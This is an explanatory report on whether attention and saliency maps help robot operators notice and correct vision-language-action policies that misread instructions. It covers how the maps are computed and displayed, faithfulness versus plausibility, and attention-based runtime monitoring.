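# Do attention and saliency maps help people detect and correct AI misinterpretations?

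## What are attention and saliency maps, and what would it mean for them to help?

Attention maps and saliency maps are pictures that mark which parts of an input a machine-learning model used most, by some measure. For a photograph, the map is usually a heat map with warm colours on the highest-scoring regions, and for a sentence it shades words. Researchers first drew these maps to study image classifiers and translation models, and now also draw them for systems that follow instructions. One hope is that the operator (the person who instructs the system, watches it and can stop or correct it) might see from the map that the system has misunderstood an instruction.

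Suppose a robot arm is at a table with a bowl, a plate and a mug. The operator types "put the bowl on the plate", but the gripper starts moving towards the mug. The arm runs on a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a single model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The operator's screen shows the camera picture and can lay a heat map over it. Does the heat map help the operator notice or correct the mistake better than the camera picture alone would?

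### Where the instruction goes wrong

The gripper can end up at the mug for different reasons. The policy may misread the words. It may read them correctly but match "bowl" to the mug, which is a failure of grounding, the matching of words to objects, places or actions in the scene. Or it may have the right words and the right object but move the arm badly. Misinterpretation covers only the first two, so a gripper that heads for the bowl and knocks it over does not count. Some errors are hard to classify. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), an evaluation of open robot policies, separates grounding errors from perception errors, in which the model fails to recognise the relevant object at all, and a mug taken for a bowl could count as either.

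How often each kind of failure happens depends heavily on the robot and on who classifies the failures. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, ran two VLA policies on 90 simulated tasks outside their fine-tuning set and labelled every instruction that ever failed. In about half of the failing instructions, the policy misread a relative reference. For example, when told to take "the middle bowl", it took the bowl in the middle of the camera image instead of the one in the middle of the row. In just under a quarter, it took the wrong object although the instruction named the right one directly. These two categories are failures of interpretation, and together they make up roughly seven in ten failing instructions. In most of the rest, the policy reached the right target but misjudged how far or how hard to move. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Body and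 Soul*, found a very different split in 193 failed runs of another policy. An estimated 24% involved the wrong target, 19% a lost place in the sequence of steps, and 53% physical execution.

Differences in method may explain part of the gap. Kwon and colleagues counted instructions, most of them new to the policies, and relied on one annotator, while Shen and colleagues counted episodes. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) suggests that movement is often a bigger problem than interpretation. Most of the policies it tested that start from a pretrained vision-language model had the right intention in 80 to 100% of cases but completed the task far less often. So even a map that showed every misinterpretation would address only some of a robot's failures, and a fair test of a map has to score interpretation separately from grasping. *APT* (2026) does this for robot policies, with a language-following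 rate that ignores whether the grasp succeeds.

### How the maps are made

Attention is a step inside the transformer, the network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer cuts its input into positions, such as pieces of words or patches of an image. When one position gathers information from the others, it compares its own query vector $q$ with a key vector $k_j$ from each position $j$, turns the comparisons into weights, and uses the weights to average the value vectors $v_j$:

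$$a_j=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_j a_j v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The attention weights $a_j$ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Suppose the query comes from the word "bowl" and the scaled comparisons are 2 for the mug, 1 for the bowl and 0 for the plate. The weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and an attention map drawn from them highlights the mug most strongly. A real model repeats this step in many layers and in several parallel "heads" per layer (the encoder of the 2017 model had six layers of eight heads), so anyone drawing a map has to choose from dozens of possible maps or average them. An attention weight measures one position's share of another's average, but not what the value vector contained or what later layers did with it.

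Gradient saliency starts from the output instead. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the score $S$ that an image classifier gives to a label and computed its derivative with respect to every pixel. The saliency of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is the largest size of that derivative over the colour channels $c$:

$$M_{ij}=\max_c\left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial I_{ijc}}\right|$$

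A gradient saliency map shows how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, but not how it would respond to a large change, such as removing the mug from the table. A classifier has one score per label, while a robot's VLA policy outputs several numbers at once for position, rotation and grip. Someone must therefore choose which number to differentiate, and the map for "move left" may differ from the map for "close the gripper".

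Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, moves the calculation from the pixels to the last convolutional layer of an image network. That layer holds a stack of feature maps $A^k$, coarse grids that each record where some visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the chosen score $y$ with respect to it, adds the grids up, and sets negative values to zero (the ReLU):

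$$L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \Big[\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big]A^k\Big)$$

with $Z$ the number of cells in a grid. It measures where the patterns that raise the score are present; it leaves out evidence against the chosen output and any detail finer than the grid, which in two of the standard networks of the time was 14 cells by 14.

Perturbation maps need no access to the inside of the model at all. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. For a region $R$ of an input $x$, the map shows

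$$\Delta(R)=f(x)-f(x\text{ with }R\text{ hidden})$$

The classifier's top label for a photograph of a Pomeranian was "Pomeranian" when most of the photograph was in view, but "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face and left a ball visible. The method measures how hiding one region changes the output, so it misses cases where either of two regions is enough to support the label and hiding only one changes little. It also requires running the model again for every position of the square. The same experiment showed that two reasonable measures can disagree about which region matters most. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the network's top convolutional layer responded to the lettering, but the output changed most when the square covered the wheel.

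All four methods show which parts of the input influenced the model, but not what the model did with the information there. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, printed two maps for one photograph of a dog. One marks the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", yet they look essentially the same. That is a bad case, and some methods are less prone to it. Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM so that the maps for "cat" and "dog" would fall on different animals. But even a map that marks the right place may not explain the model's answer. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, discuss an astronaut on the moon whom a classifier labelled a shovel. A heat map marks the influential regions but doesn't show why they led to that label. Their method, which breaks the network's activity into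 recurring concepts, suggested that the network had picked up dirt, which is common in pictures labelled "shovel", and ski trousers, which people often wear to shovel snow.

At the table, a bright patch on the mug could mean that the policy mistook the mug for the bowl, but it could equally mean that the policy found the bowl and is steering around the mug to reach it.

### Faithful maps and convincing maps

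Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that people easily confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation is faithful.

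The bowl example shows how a map can be plausible without being faithful, and the reverse. Suppose the policy never used the word "bowl" and went where its training demonstrations usually went in similar scenes, which happens to be where the mug now stands. A saliency method that tends to pick out strong edges might still highlight the rim of the bowl. The operator sees the object they named highlighted and relaxes, but the map is unfaithful. Now suppose a better method highlights a bare patch of table beside the plate because that patch drove the movement. This map is faithful and more valuable than the first, but the operator may well dismiss it as noise.

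So asking people whether a map looks right cannot show that it is faithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of assessments of faithfulness altogether. Researchers instead test faithfulness on the model, for instance by erasing the regions a map marks and checking whether the output changes.

A map can be useful without being faithful, though. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map over text that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The map contains no information about the model's reasoning, but a user who trusts the model when the map looks sensible will still make better decisions. Such a map could help an operator decide whether to stop the robot, but it wouldn't help them tell the robot what it got wrong, because it doesn't show what caused the error.

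### What has to hold for a map to help

For the heat map to rescue the bowl task, four things have to be true, each resting on the one before:

1. The map comes out differently when the policy has misinterpreted the instruction than when it has not.
2. The operator sees the difference.
3. The operator draws the right conclusion from it.
4. The operator's correction reaches the system and changes what it does.

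Whether the map differs at all depends on the model, and can also depend on which map one draws. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, changed an instruction from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce with both in view. Attention from the word for the target stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot grasped it. An operator who saw that map would have had a usable warning, though this is a single example and Jiang and colleagues do not claim that the attention played a causal role. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*, measured attention to the instruction itself in a simulated robot on its way to one of two identical bowls. Late in the approach, the parts of the model that generate the movement still gave the instruction 92% of the attention they had given it at the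 start. When the instruction then switched to the other bowl, the action showed only 13% of the required change of direction and the robot delivered the original bowl, even though an attention map over the words would have looked normal.

Seeing the difference depends partly on the map's resolution. If the bowl and the mug stand side by side, a 14-by-14 grid may put both under one blob. Drawing the right conclusion is harder, because the mug may be bright even if the model hasn't misinterpreted anything. In user studies, according to Fel and colleagues' summary, heat maps have failed to help or helped only marginally.

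The correction then has to change what the robot does. In the two-bowl task, the policies that Li and colleagues tested followed a changed instruction in 80 of 80 trials when it came at the start, but in 2 of 80 when it came 15 control steps later, well before the gripper closed on anything. The form of the correction also matters. Kwon and colleagues turn an operator's sentence into a small push on the arm ("down, more, in the first half second"), which repairs many near misses, but such a push cannot specify "the other bowl". Shen and colleagues used a vision-language model as the supervisor instead of a person. It intervened in 35 failed attempts at a skill, and 22 of them still did not reach their goal.

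These losses multiply. If each of the four conditions holds four times in five, given the ones before, the operator repairs 0.8⁴ of the misinterpretations, or 41%. Corrections also do damage, since an operator who misjudges a harmless map will interrupt a robot that was doing fine. Kwon and colleagues write the net gain from a correction as

$$\Delta = p\,\rho-(1-p)\,\beta$$

where $p$ is the rate of failure without correction, $\rho$ the share of failures that the correction repairs and $\beta$ the share of successes that it breaks. In one of their tasks, replaying a correction on all 50 episodes rescued 5 of 9 failures and ruined 8 of 41 successes. The same sum applies to interventions that a map prompts. With a misinterpretation in one run out of ten and 41% of them repaired, an operator who spoils more than about one good run in 22 leaves the robot worse off than if nobody had touched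 it. The rarer the mistakes, the less room there is for false alarms.

### With the map and without it

Without a map, an operator can still see the gripper heading for the mug, and most people would realize from that alone that something is wrong. The map's contribution is the difference between how many misinterpretations people stop with it and how many they stop without it. Suppose operators with maps stop 70 of 100 misinterpretations. If they stop 68 from the camera picture alone, the map adds 2, but if they stop only 40, it adds 30. An experiment therefore has to include a condition in which people see the system's output and no map.

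Ideally, the same people should work both with and without the map, because operators differ greatly in skill and in how readily they press the stop button, and in small groups those differences can hide the map's effect. They should see different episodes of similar difficulty in each condition, because an episode they have already seen won't surprise them. Half should start with the map, so that improvement from practice isn't mistaken for a benefit of the map. The study should also count false alarms in both conditions, because a map that only makes people nervous would otherwise seem to help.

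A map is most likely to improve on the camera view by revealing mistakes earlier. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the policy stopped responding to new instructions 30 to 40 steps before the robot touched anything. By the time an operator can see the mistake in the arm's path, it may be too late to correct it with a new instruction. A map that showed within the first few steps that the robot had the wrong target would give the operator information the camera image can't. An experiment that records only whether people eventually notice the mistake would miss this benefit.

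Questionnaires are no substitute for any of this. People who have seen a map can report more trust in the system, or more satisfaction with the explanation, and still catch fewer errors. More trust is an improvement only where the system is right. Where it is wrong, more trust means overreliance, the acceptance of a wrong output. A plausible map is likely to raise trust in both cases, so users could rate a map highly even if it highlights the bowl while the gripper closes on the mug. Selvaraju and colleagues did test a judgement that has a right answer. They report that their maps helped untrained users tell a stronger network from a weaker one even when both made identical predictions. But choosing between two networks is a different task from catching one wrong reach. For systems that assist a human decision-maker, Jacovi and Goldberg name the user's performance at the task as the final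 measure. For the operator at the table, that means catching misinterpretations, leaving good runs alone, and getting bowls onto the plate.

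## How can a map show which object an instruction was matched to?

A VLA policy computes a very large number of attention weights, but it doesn't store a picture of the object it has matched to "bowl". To show the match, whoever builds the operator's display has to select some of these weights, combine them and colour the camera image accordingly. Different reasonable choices can highlight either the bowl or the mug.

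### From tokens to a heat map

The policy first turns each image patch and each piece of a word into a vector called a token. A 224-by-224-pixel image cut into 14-by-14-pixel patches gives a 16-by-16 grid, or 256 image tokens. The instruction becomes a few text tokens, roughly one per word. Many policies also have action tokens, which represent the movement the policy is generating. In π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence that appears in many of these studies, the action tokens start as random noise, and the model refines them over several rounds into a short run of movements.

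The next step is to choose which token's attention to draw, because each token has its own attention weights over the tokens it can attend to. The weights from "bowl" to the image tokens make a word-to-image map, and the weights from the action tokens to the same image tokens make an action-to-image map. *LatBot* (2025), a paper on training robot policies, uses the last token of the instruction to represent the whole sentence. For "put the bowl on the plate", a map from that token could mark the bowl, the plate or both, so it can't show which object the model matched to the word "bowl".

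There is still a separate map for every head in every layer. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, drew action-to-image maps from 16 action tokens over ten rounds of refinement, which makes 160 maps for each head in each layer. They averaged all of them. With $A^{(l,h)}_{q,p}$ for the attention that token $q$ gives to patch $p$ in layer $l$ and head $h$, a plain average is

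$$a_p=\frac{1}{LHQ}\sum_{l,h,q}A^{(l,h)}_{q,p}$$

where $L$, $H$ and $Q$ are the numbers of layers, heads and chosen tokens (the rounds of refinement add one more average). Averaging is simple, but it can bury a specialised head. If one head out of eight puts 80% of its attention on the mug and the other seven put 5% there, the average is 14%.

Some researchers select maps instead of averaging them. *LatBot* computes the map of every head in every layer and displays the one with the lowest spatial entropy, meaning its bright cells are the most tightly clumped. The resulting map is clean, but the attention it shows did not necessarily affect the movement. *When and What to Prune?* (2026), which discards image tokens to make policies faster, also uses concentration. It measures how much of each layer's attention from action to image falls on the highest-scoring patches. This is a sensible criterion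 for saving computation, but it has a drawback for an operator, because a policy that has confidently picked the wrong object may also produce a very concentrated map.

A third option is to weight attention by gradients, so that heads with more influence on the output count for more. One common form is

$$a_p\propto\sum_{l,h,q}\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^{(l,h)}_{q,p}}\,A^{(l,h)}_{q,p}\right)$$

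where $y$ is the chosen output number. Suppose one head gives the mug 0.8 and the bowl 0.1, with a gradient of 0.05 for both, and another gives the mug 0.1 and the bowl 0.5, with a gradient of 1. The plain average favours the mug, 0.45 to 0.30. The gradient-weighted sum favours the bowl, 0.51 to 0.14. For an operator who wants to know what drove the movement, the second map is the better bet, though it inherits the limits of gradient saliency.

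Finally, the software stretches the coarse grid over the photograph, usually with smoothing. The smooth edges make the map look more precise than it is. In the 16-by-16 grid, a bowl may occupy only half a dozen cells.

### Where the word went and what the movement drew on

Word-to-image and action-to-image maps can highlight different parts of the same image. A word-to-image map is closer to the ordinary meaning of "matched to", because it shows where in the image the model's representation of "bowl" gathered information. An action-to-image map shows which parts of the image supplied information for the movement, including the named object, the gripper, the obstacles and the place where the object has to go.

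*LiLa-WAM* (2026) shows that attention can differ between tokens within a single policy. A token that supplies context about the task attended mostly to the objects involved, such as a fan and the pad it belonged on, while the action tokens attended more to the arm and gripper. In the paper's layer-by-layer maps, however, the action tokens appeared to concentrate on the fan, so even a statement like "the action tokens attend to the gripper" depends on how the layers were combined. *Bridging the Semantic-Action Gap in Visual Token Pruning for Efficient VLA Inference* (2025) found a similar split between stages of processing. Attention was broad while the model read the image and instruction but localised while it generated the action, and the important patches in the two stages only partly overlapped.

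A word-to-image map can mislead an operator by highlighting the right object while the robot reaches elsewhere. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, moved objects in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, and measured attention from the object's name to the image. In π0.5, the attention followed the object. When they moved a wine bottle, for example, attention on its new position rose from 0% to 30%. But in 200 episodes with moved objects, the gripper first closed on the requested object only 42 times. It usually went to where that object had stood during training.

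To find out why, Zhang and colleagues blocked two routes by which the instruction can influence the movement. In the first, information from the object's name passes through the image tokens to the action tokens. In the second, it passes directly from the words to the action tokens. By a stricter count, the unmodified policy reached the moved object in 29 of the 200 episodes. Blocking the route through the image cut that to 0 and reduced the action tokens' attention to the object. Blocking the direct route raised it to 64, yet the action tokens' attention to the object changed little. The tendency to reach towards the old place had come from the words without passing through the image tokens, so a heat map over the image can't show it. A heat map over the words could show that the action tokens were attending to "bottle", but not which place the policy associated with the word.

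The word-to-image map also doesn't work for every policy. Zhang and colleagues found that name attention did not follow the moved object in π0 and π0-FAST, two relatives of π0.5 built on the same vision-language model. With those policies, an operator would learn very little about the current scene from a word-to-image map. Anyone who wants to display such a map should first move some objects and check that the bright patch moves with them.

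The check has to cover a whole run, because attention can shift during it. In *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, Lee, Mo and Han (2025) tried teaching a policy a new token for one person's cup. The token could identify the cup in still images, but the attention it produced shifted from frame to frame once the robot was moving.

Together, the maps could still help an operator choose a correction. If the robot heads for the mug and the map for the word "bowl" also highlights the mug, the robot probably matched the word to the wrong object, and a better description of the bowl might fix that. If the map highlights the bowl but the arm still goes to the mug, rewording the object's name is less likely to help.

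### Putting a number on each object

A heat map leaves the viewer to judge by eye how much colour lies on each object. Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *OGAM*, replace that judgement with an attention share. They scale the patch attention so that it adds up to 1 over the image, find the outline of each object, and compute

$$s_o=\sum_p a_p\,c_{p,o}$$

where $a_p$ is the attention on patch $p$ and $c_{p,o}$ is the fraction of that patch which object $o$ covers.

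Suppose an image has four patches, with attention 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. A bowl covers all of the first patch and half of the second, and a stove covers all of the third and half of the fourth. The bowl's share of the attention is 0.40 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.55, and the stove's is 0.20 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.25. The remaining 0.20 falls on the bare table.

The scaling step hides how much of the total attention goes to the image. Action tokens also attend to the words and to one another, and Yu and colleagues found that the split varies a lot between policies. One policy gave its largest share to the image, another to the text, and a third to the action tokens. If only 30% of the attention goes to the image, the bowl's 0.55 is about 17% of the total.

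An object's share of attention also depends on its size. If attention were spread evenly, a stove that fills a quarter of the image would get a quarter of the attention. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by comparing the attention on an object with the average over the image, which is the same as dividing the object's share of attention by the fraction of the image it covers. In the four-patch example, the bowl and the stove each cover 37.5% of the image, so the adjustment doesn't change their order. The bowl gets 0.55/0.375, or about 1.5 times the average, and the stove gets about 0.7 times the average.

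In a more realistic picture, adjusting for size can reverse the order. Suppose the bowl covers 6 of 256 patches and has a share of 0.10, while the stove covers 64 patches and has 0.30. The stove has the larger raw share, but after the adjustment the bowl is at 4.3 times the average and the stove at 1.2. The adjusted number seems the fairer guide to which object the model singled out, but it is unreliable for small objects. A bottle cap that fills a single patch and receives 2% of the attention by chance would score 5.1, higher than the bowl. It is also easy to read too much into a high score. After fine-tuning, the name attention in π0.5 reached 6.4 times the image average on the moved object, but if that object covered 2% of the picture, 87% of the attention would still be elsewhere.

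Calculating each object's share of attention requires outlines of the objects, which come from another system. Darwish and colleagues mostly used exact outlines from the simulator. They also tried using one model to detect the objects in the first frame and a second to track them afterwards. At the resolution of their images, these two models merged a cabinet's three drawers and body into one object. Attention shares based on those outlines could not show that a robot told to open the middle drawer had picked the top one.

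To compare different instructions, Darwish and colleagues group the attention shares by role: the named objects together, the strongest competitor, everything else, and the gripper. For "put the bowl on the plate", the bowl and plate count together, and the stove is the competitor if it has the largest share among the other objects. This grouping suits the runtime monitor they built, and it would show a mug drawing attention away from both named objects. But it can't show whether the policy is attending to the bowl or the plate when it should be picking up the bowl.

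### How much the display decides

Yu and colleagues describe in unusual detail how they turn the numbers into colours. After averaging, they scale each map so that its values add up to 1, then subtract the policy's mean map over 100 reference frames from 20 tasks. They keep only the positive values, divide them by the 99th percentile, cap the results at 1, and raise them to the power 0.6, which brightens the weaker areas.

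To illustrate this with the four patches from before, we can assume that the policy's usual attention to them is 0.40, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.25. We use the largest value in place of the 99th percentile because four patches are too few to estimate a percentile.

| Patch | Contents | Attention | Usual attention | Excess kept | Brightness on screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bowl | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
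| 2 | half bowl, half table | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| 3 | stove | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 4 | half stove, half table | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

After the mean is subtracted, the stove is the brightest thing in the picture, and the patch with the most attention is blank. The subtraction is reasonable because policies often attend heavily to the same spots whatever the task. Yu and colleagues say it removes those spots so that the effect of the current scene stands out. But the map now shows where attention is higher than usual instead of where it is high. An operator who doesn't know that could think the robot was going for the stove and stop it when it was going for the bowl.

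If each map is scaled to its own 99th percentile, its brightest patches always reach full colour, so a faint preference looks as strong as an overwhelming one. Raising values to the power of 0.6 turns 0.1 into 0.25. Yu and colleagues also draw difference maps between two policies by subtracting these brightness values and greying out differences below 0.25. Two patches with values of 0.1 and 0 before the power step would just pass this threshold and show up as different, while values of 1.0 and 0.8 would look the same.

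*WorldGuide* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) colours only the top 3 to 10% of the attention mass in its action-to-image maps. Applied to the four patches, that rule would colour at most the first one and leave out the stove, which has a quarter of the attention. Two published methods therefore highlight different objects, the stove and the bowl, from the same attention weights.

People need to know the task to interpret even a carefully processed map. In one scene from Yu and colleagues, the instruction was to put a white mug on the left plate and a yellow and white mug on the right plate. One policy's map concentrated on the mug already in the gripper, while a second policy's map put more weight on the other mug. An operator could read the second map as a sign that the robot had confused the mugs, but it could equally reflect the next step of the same instruction.

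### Maps trained as a separate output

Another approach is to train a small extra network to produce the map. Park, Jeong and Gong (2026), in *Premover*, did this for a robot that starts moving before the operator has finished speaking. They left the policy itself frozen and took its internal vectors for image patches and words from all layers, mixed in learned proportions. Two small networks bring these vectors into a common space, where the system scores each patch $i$ by its best match with any word $j$ heard so far:

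$$p_i=\sigma\Big(\beta\max_j\,\langle z_{\text{img},i},\,z_{\text{lang},j}\rangle\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps its input to the range from 0 to 1, $\beta$ is fixed at 6, and the angle brackets denote similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1. A patch with similarity 0.5 to some word scores 0.95, and one with similarity −0.5 scores 0.05. Park and colleagues call the resulting scores a focus map.

The focus map is trained on outlines of the correct objects. It is trained to mark the object to pick up until the gripper closes, and the destination from shortly afterwards. If the words so far have not identified either, it is trained to stay blank. The focus map is better than attention for spotting ambiguity because attention weights have to add up to 1, so some patches must receive weight whether or not they match, while focus scores can all be high or all be low. If there are two bowls and the operator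 has only said "pick up the bowl", both can score 0.95, and if nothing matches, the whole map can stay dark. Park and colleagues show examples in which the frozen policy's own map is scattered over the scene while the focus map is concentrated on the named item.

The map is neat, though, because the extra network was trained to mark the object that the instruction names. It predicts the right answer from information inside the policy, but doesn't show which object the policy has chosen. In *Premover*, the focus map can influence the movement by dimming the image outside a candidate region, but in the version that Park and colleagues evaluated, this begins only after the gripper has first closed. During the first reach, the arm follows the policy's ordinary predictions. The focus map could therefore mark the bowl correctly while the gripper travels to the mug, as happened with π0.5's word-to-image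 map when objects were moved. In a test on one policy, the separate component that decides when to start moving raised success from 58.4% to 92.2%, and adding the focus map raised it to 93.8%.

A map can also be trained to mark the regions that matter for the action rather than those that match the instruction's words. *ActGaze* (2026) does this by training a "gaze" output with counterfactual changes to the images. The gaze values sum to 1 across the patches of all camera views, so a region can look dimmer just because another camera has a better view.

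The two kinds of map therefore support different claims. A map read off the model supports claims about what happened in the computation, though not about whether it mattered. A focus map supports claims about where the named object is, and anyone with outlines of the objects can check how often it is right. An operator may find the focus map most useful as a second check. If it marks the bowl and the arm is heading for the mug, something is wrong, whatever the policy's attention looks like.

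### Maps as evidence in robotics papers

Robotics papers often print a few maps to show that a policy has matched its instructions to the right objects. Liu and colleagues write that the bright spots in *WorldGuide* consistently fall on the manipulated object, and conclude that attention leads the policy to base its decisions on the relevant regions. They show example scenes but don't count how often this holds. *LatBot* compares its method with π0.5 using the most concentrated map from each, so both maps look tidier than a typical one. Yu and colleagues are more careful, adding average attention shares over 100 frames to their examples and claiming only that the maps "describe where attention goes". Zhang and colleagues give the most evidence, with averages over nine objects and interventions that change where the robot's arm ends up.

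None of these studies tested whether operators can interpret the maps. Yu and colleagues state that their study had no human participants, and the experiments in *WorldGuide*, *Premover* and *OGAM* measure robots and monitoring software. The printed examples are also easier to read than a live display would be. A reader who sees a bright mug in a figure and is told that the robot picked it up will find the map convincing, but an operator has to interpret the same bright patch before the robot has picked anything up.

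## When a robot misreads an instruction, does its attention show it?

The first condition for a useful map is that it changes when the policy misreads an instruction. Researchers can test this without showing anyone a map, but they need many misread instructions. An easy way to get them is to keep the scene the same and change the words of the instruction.

### Asking for a different object

Jiang and colleagues took scenes in which each policy had learned to fetch one object and changed the instruction to name another. "Pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" became "pick up the milk and place it in the basket", with the milk in view and within reach. They tested two VLA policies, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, and two "world-action models", FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. An attempt means the robot clearly committed to an object, whether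 or not it completed the task.

| Setting | Policy | Attempted new object | Completed with new object | Attempted old object | Completed with old object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
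| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

The policies seem to have learned which object belongs to which scene. Clumsiness doesn't explain these results, because in simulation π0.5 rarely went for the new object but usually completed the task when it did. When Jiang and colleagues replaced object names with random nouns such as "volcano", π0.5 still completed the original task in 96.6% of episodes in the same group of simulated tasks, compared with 98.2% with the proper instruction. The words did matter in LIBERO-Goal, a group of tasks that differ in their goals, where a random sentence cut π0.5's success from 98.0% to 11.7%.

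The policies still encoded the new object's name. Jiang and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the requested object from the internal vectors of π0.5 and GR00T. The probes were almost always right, in simulation and on real-robot data. This is not very surprising, because they read the vectors of the instruction's own tokens, which include the object's name. The result rules out the simplest explanation, that the name disappears inside the model, but it doesn't show that the part of the policy that generates movement uses the name.

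To find out how much the words contribute to the movement, Jiang and colleagues went a step beyond attention weights. For an action token $i$ and a source token $j$, they added up the vectors that $j$ actually passes to $i$ over all layers $l$ and heads $h$, and compared their lengths:

$$e_{ij}=\sum_{l,h}A^{(l,h)}_{ij}\,v^{(l,h)}_{j}W^{(l,h)},\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{\lVert e_{ij}\rVert}{\sum_{m}\lVert e_{im}\rVert}$$

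Here $A$ is the attention weight, $v$ the value vector and $W$ the head's output matrix. In π0.5, the instruction tokens supplied 26 to 28% of the total on LIBERO, about 10% on the real robot and under 2% on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots. In GR00T, they supplied 19 to 23% on LIBERO, 13.5% on the real robot and about 12% on RoboTwin 2.0.

Comparing the two policies suggests that an instruction's words can affect a policy's behavior even when they contribute little. GR00T's words had a smaller share than π0.5's on LIBERO, yet a random sentence hurt GR00T's performance more in all four LIBERO task groups. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) also found GR00T N1.7 more sensitive than π0.5 to changes in wording. However, GR00T switched to the newly requested object less often. Showing operators how much a robot was attending to the words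 would therefore do little to help them predict whether it would follow the instruction.

The barbecue-sauce example is the closest thing in this work to an operator's heat map. Jiang and colleagues call it representative, but they don't count how often attention from the new object's name stayed on the old object across the 60 combinations of scene and target in their simulated set. The example illustrates one misreading that a map could have revealed, and they don't claim that the attention caused the misreading.

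The example also seems to conflict with *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, where attention from an object's name in π0.5 followed the object to its new position. Both results can be right, since one experiment changed the word and the other moved the object. A policy that attends to whichever object it usually fetches could follow that object when it moves, but still attend to it when the instruction names a different one. Anyone who wants to rely on a word-to-image map should run both tests.

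### Comparing a run with a successful one

An attention map can look wrong even on ordinary runs. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) examined OpenVLA, an open-source policy, and found diffuse maps that often highlighted the background or distracting objects. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured action-to-image attention in OpenVLA and π0.5 during ten long LIBERO tasks. It compared the tenth of the image patches that got the most attention with the outlines of the task's objects. The shared area was only about 14 or 15% of the combined area. Counting the robot as part of the target raised this to 20% for OpenVLA and 22% for π0.5. Part of the poor overlap is due to object size, because a tenth of a 256-patch image is 26 patches, and an object that fills 8 of them can't score above 31%. Still, an operator who treated every bright patch off the target as a warning would stop the robot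 constantly.

OGAM, the runtime monitor that Darwish and colleagues built, avoids judging single maps. It follows attention through the whole run and asks whether it still resembles a run that succeeded. At each moment, the monitor takes the square roots of the attention shares for the four roles (named objects $u$, strongest competitor $m$, remaining objects $r$ and gripper $g$), so that one large share doesn't swamp the rest:

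$$f=(\sqrt{u},\sqrt{m},\sqrt{r},\sqrt{g})$$

Suppose that at some point in a successful run the shares were 0.64, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.16. The square roots are 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. If the current run has shares of 0.49, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.16, the square roots are 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, and the differences add up to 0.2. If the competitor instead has 0.49 and the named objects have 0.09, the differences add up to 1.0.

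Two good runs seldom go at the same speed, so comparing the fourth second of one with the fourth second of the other could raise a false alarm. Darwish and colleagues use dynamic time warping, a method that looks for the cheapest way to match two sequences while keeping each in order. With $c(i,j)$ for the difference between sample $i$ of the current run and sample $j$ of the successful one, the lowest total cost is

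$$D(i,j)=c(i,j)+\min\{D(i-1,j),\;D(i,j-1),\;D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

The three options are to pause one run, pause the other, or advance both. Hesitating over the bowl for two extra seconds adds little to the measured difference between the runs, but turning to the stove adds a difference that pausing cannot remove.

The monitor turns these costs into two scores. An "on-track" score compares the run so far with the best-matching opening stretch of the successful run, and rises when attention departs from that stretch. A "completion" score checks whether the whole sequence has appeared, which catches a robot that gets stuck on its first object. The monitor compares each score with its average over successful runs of the same task. It stops the robot if either score stays more than $q$ standard deviations above that average for three seconds, ignoring the first two seconds of the run.

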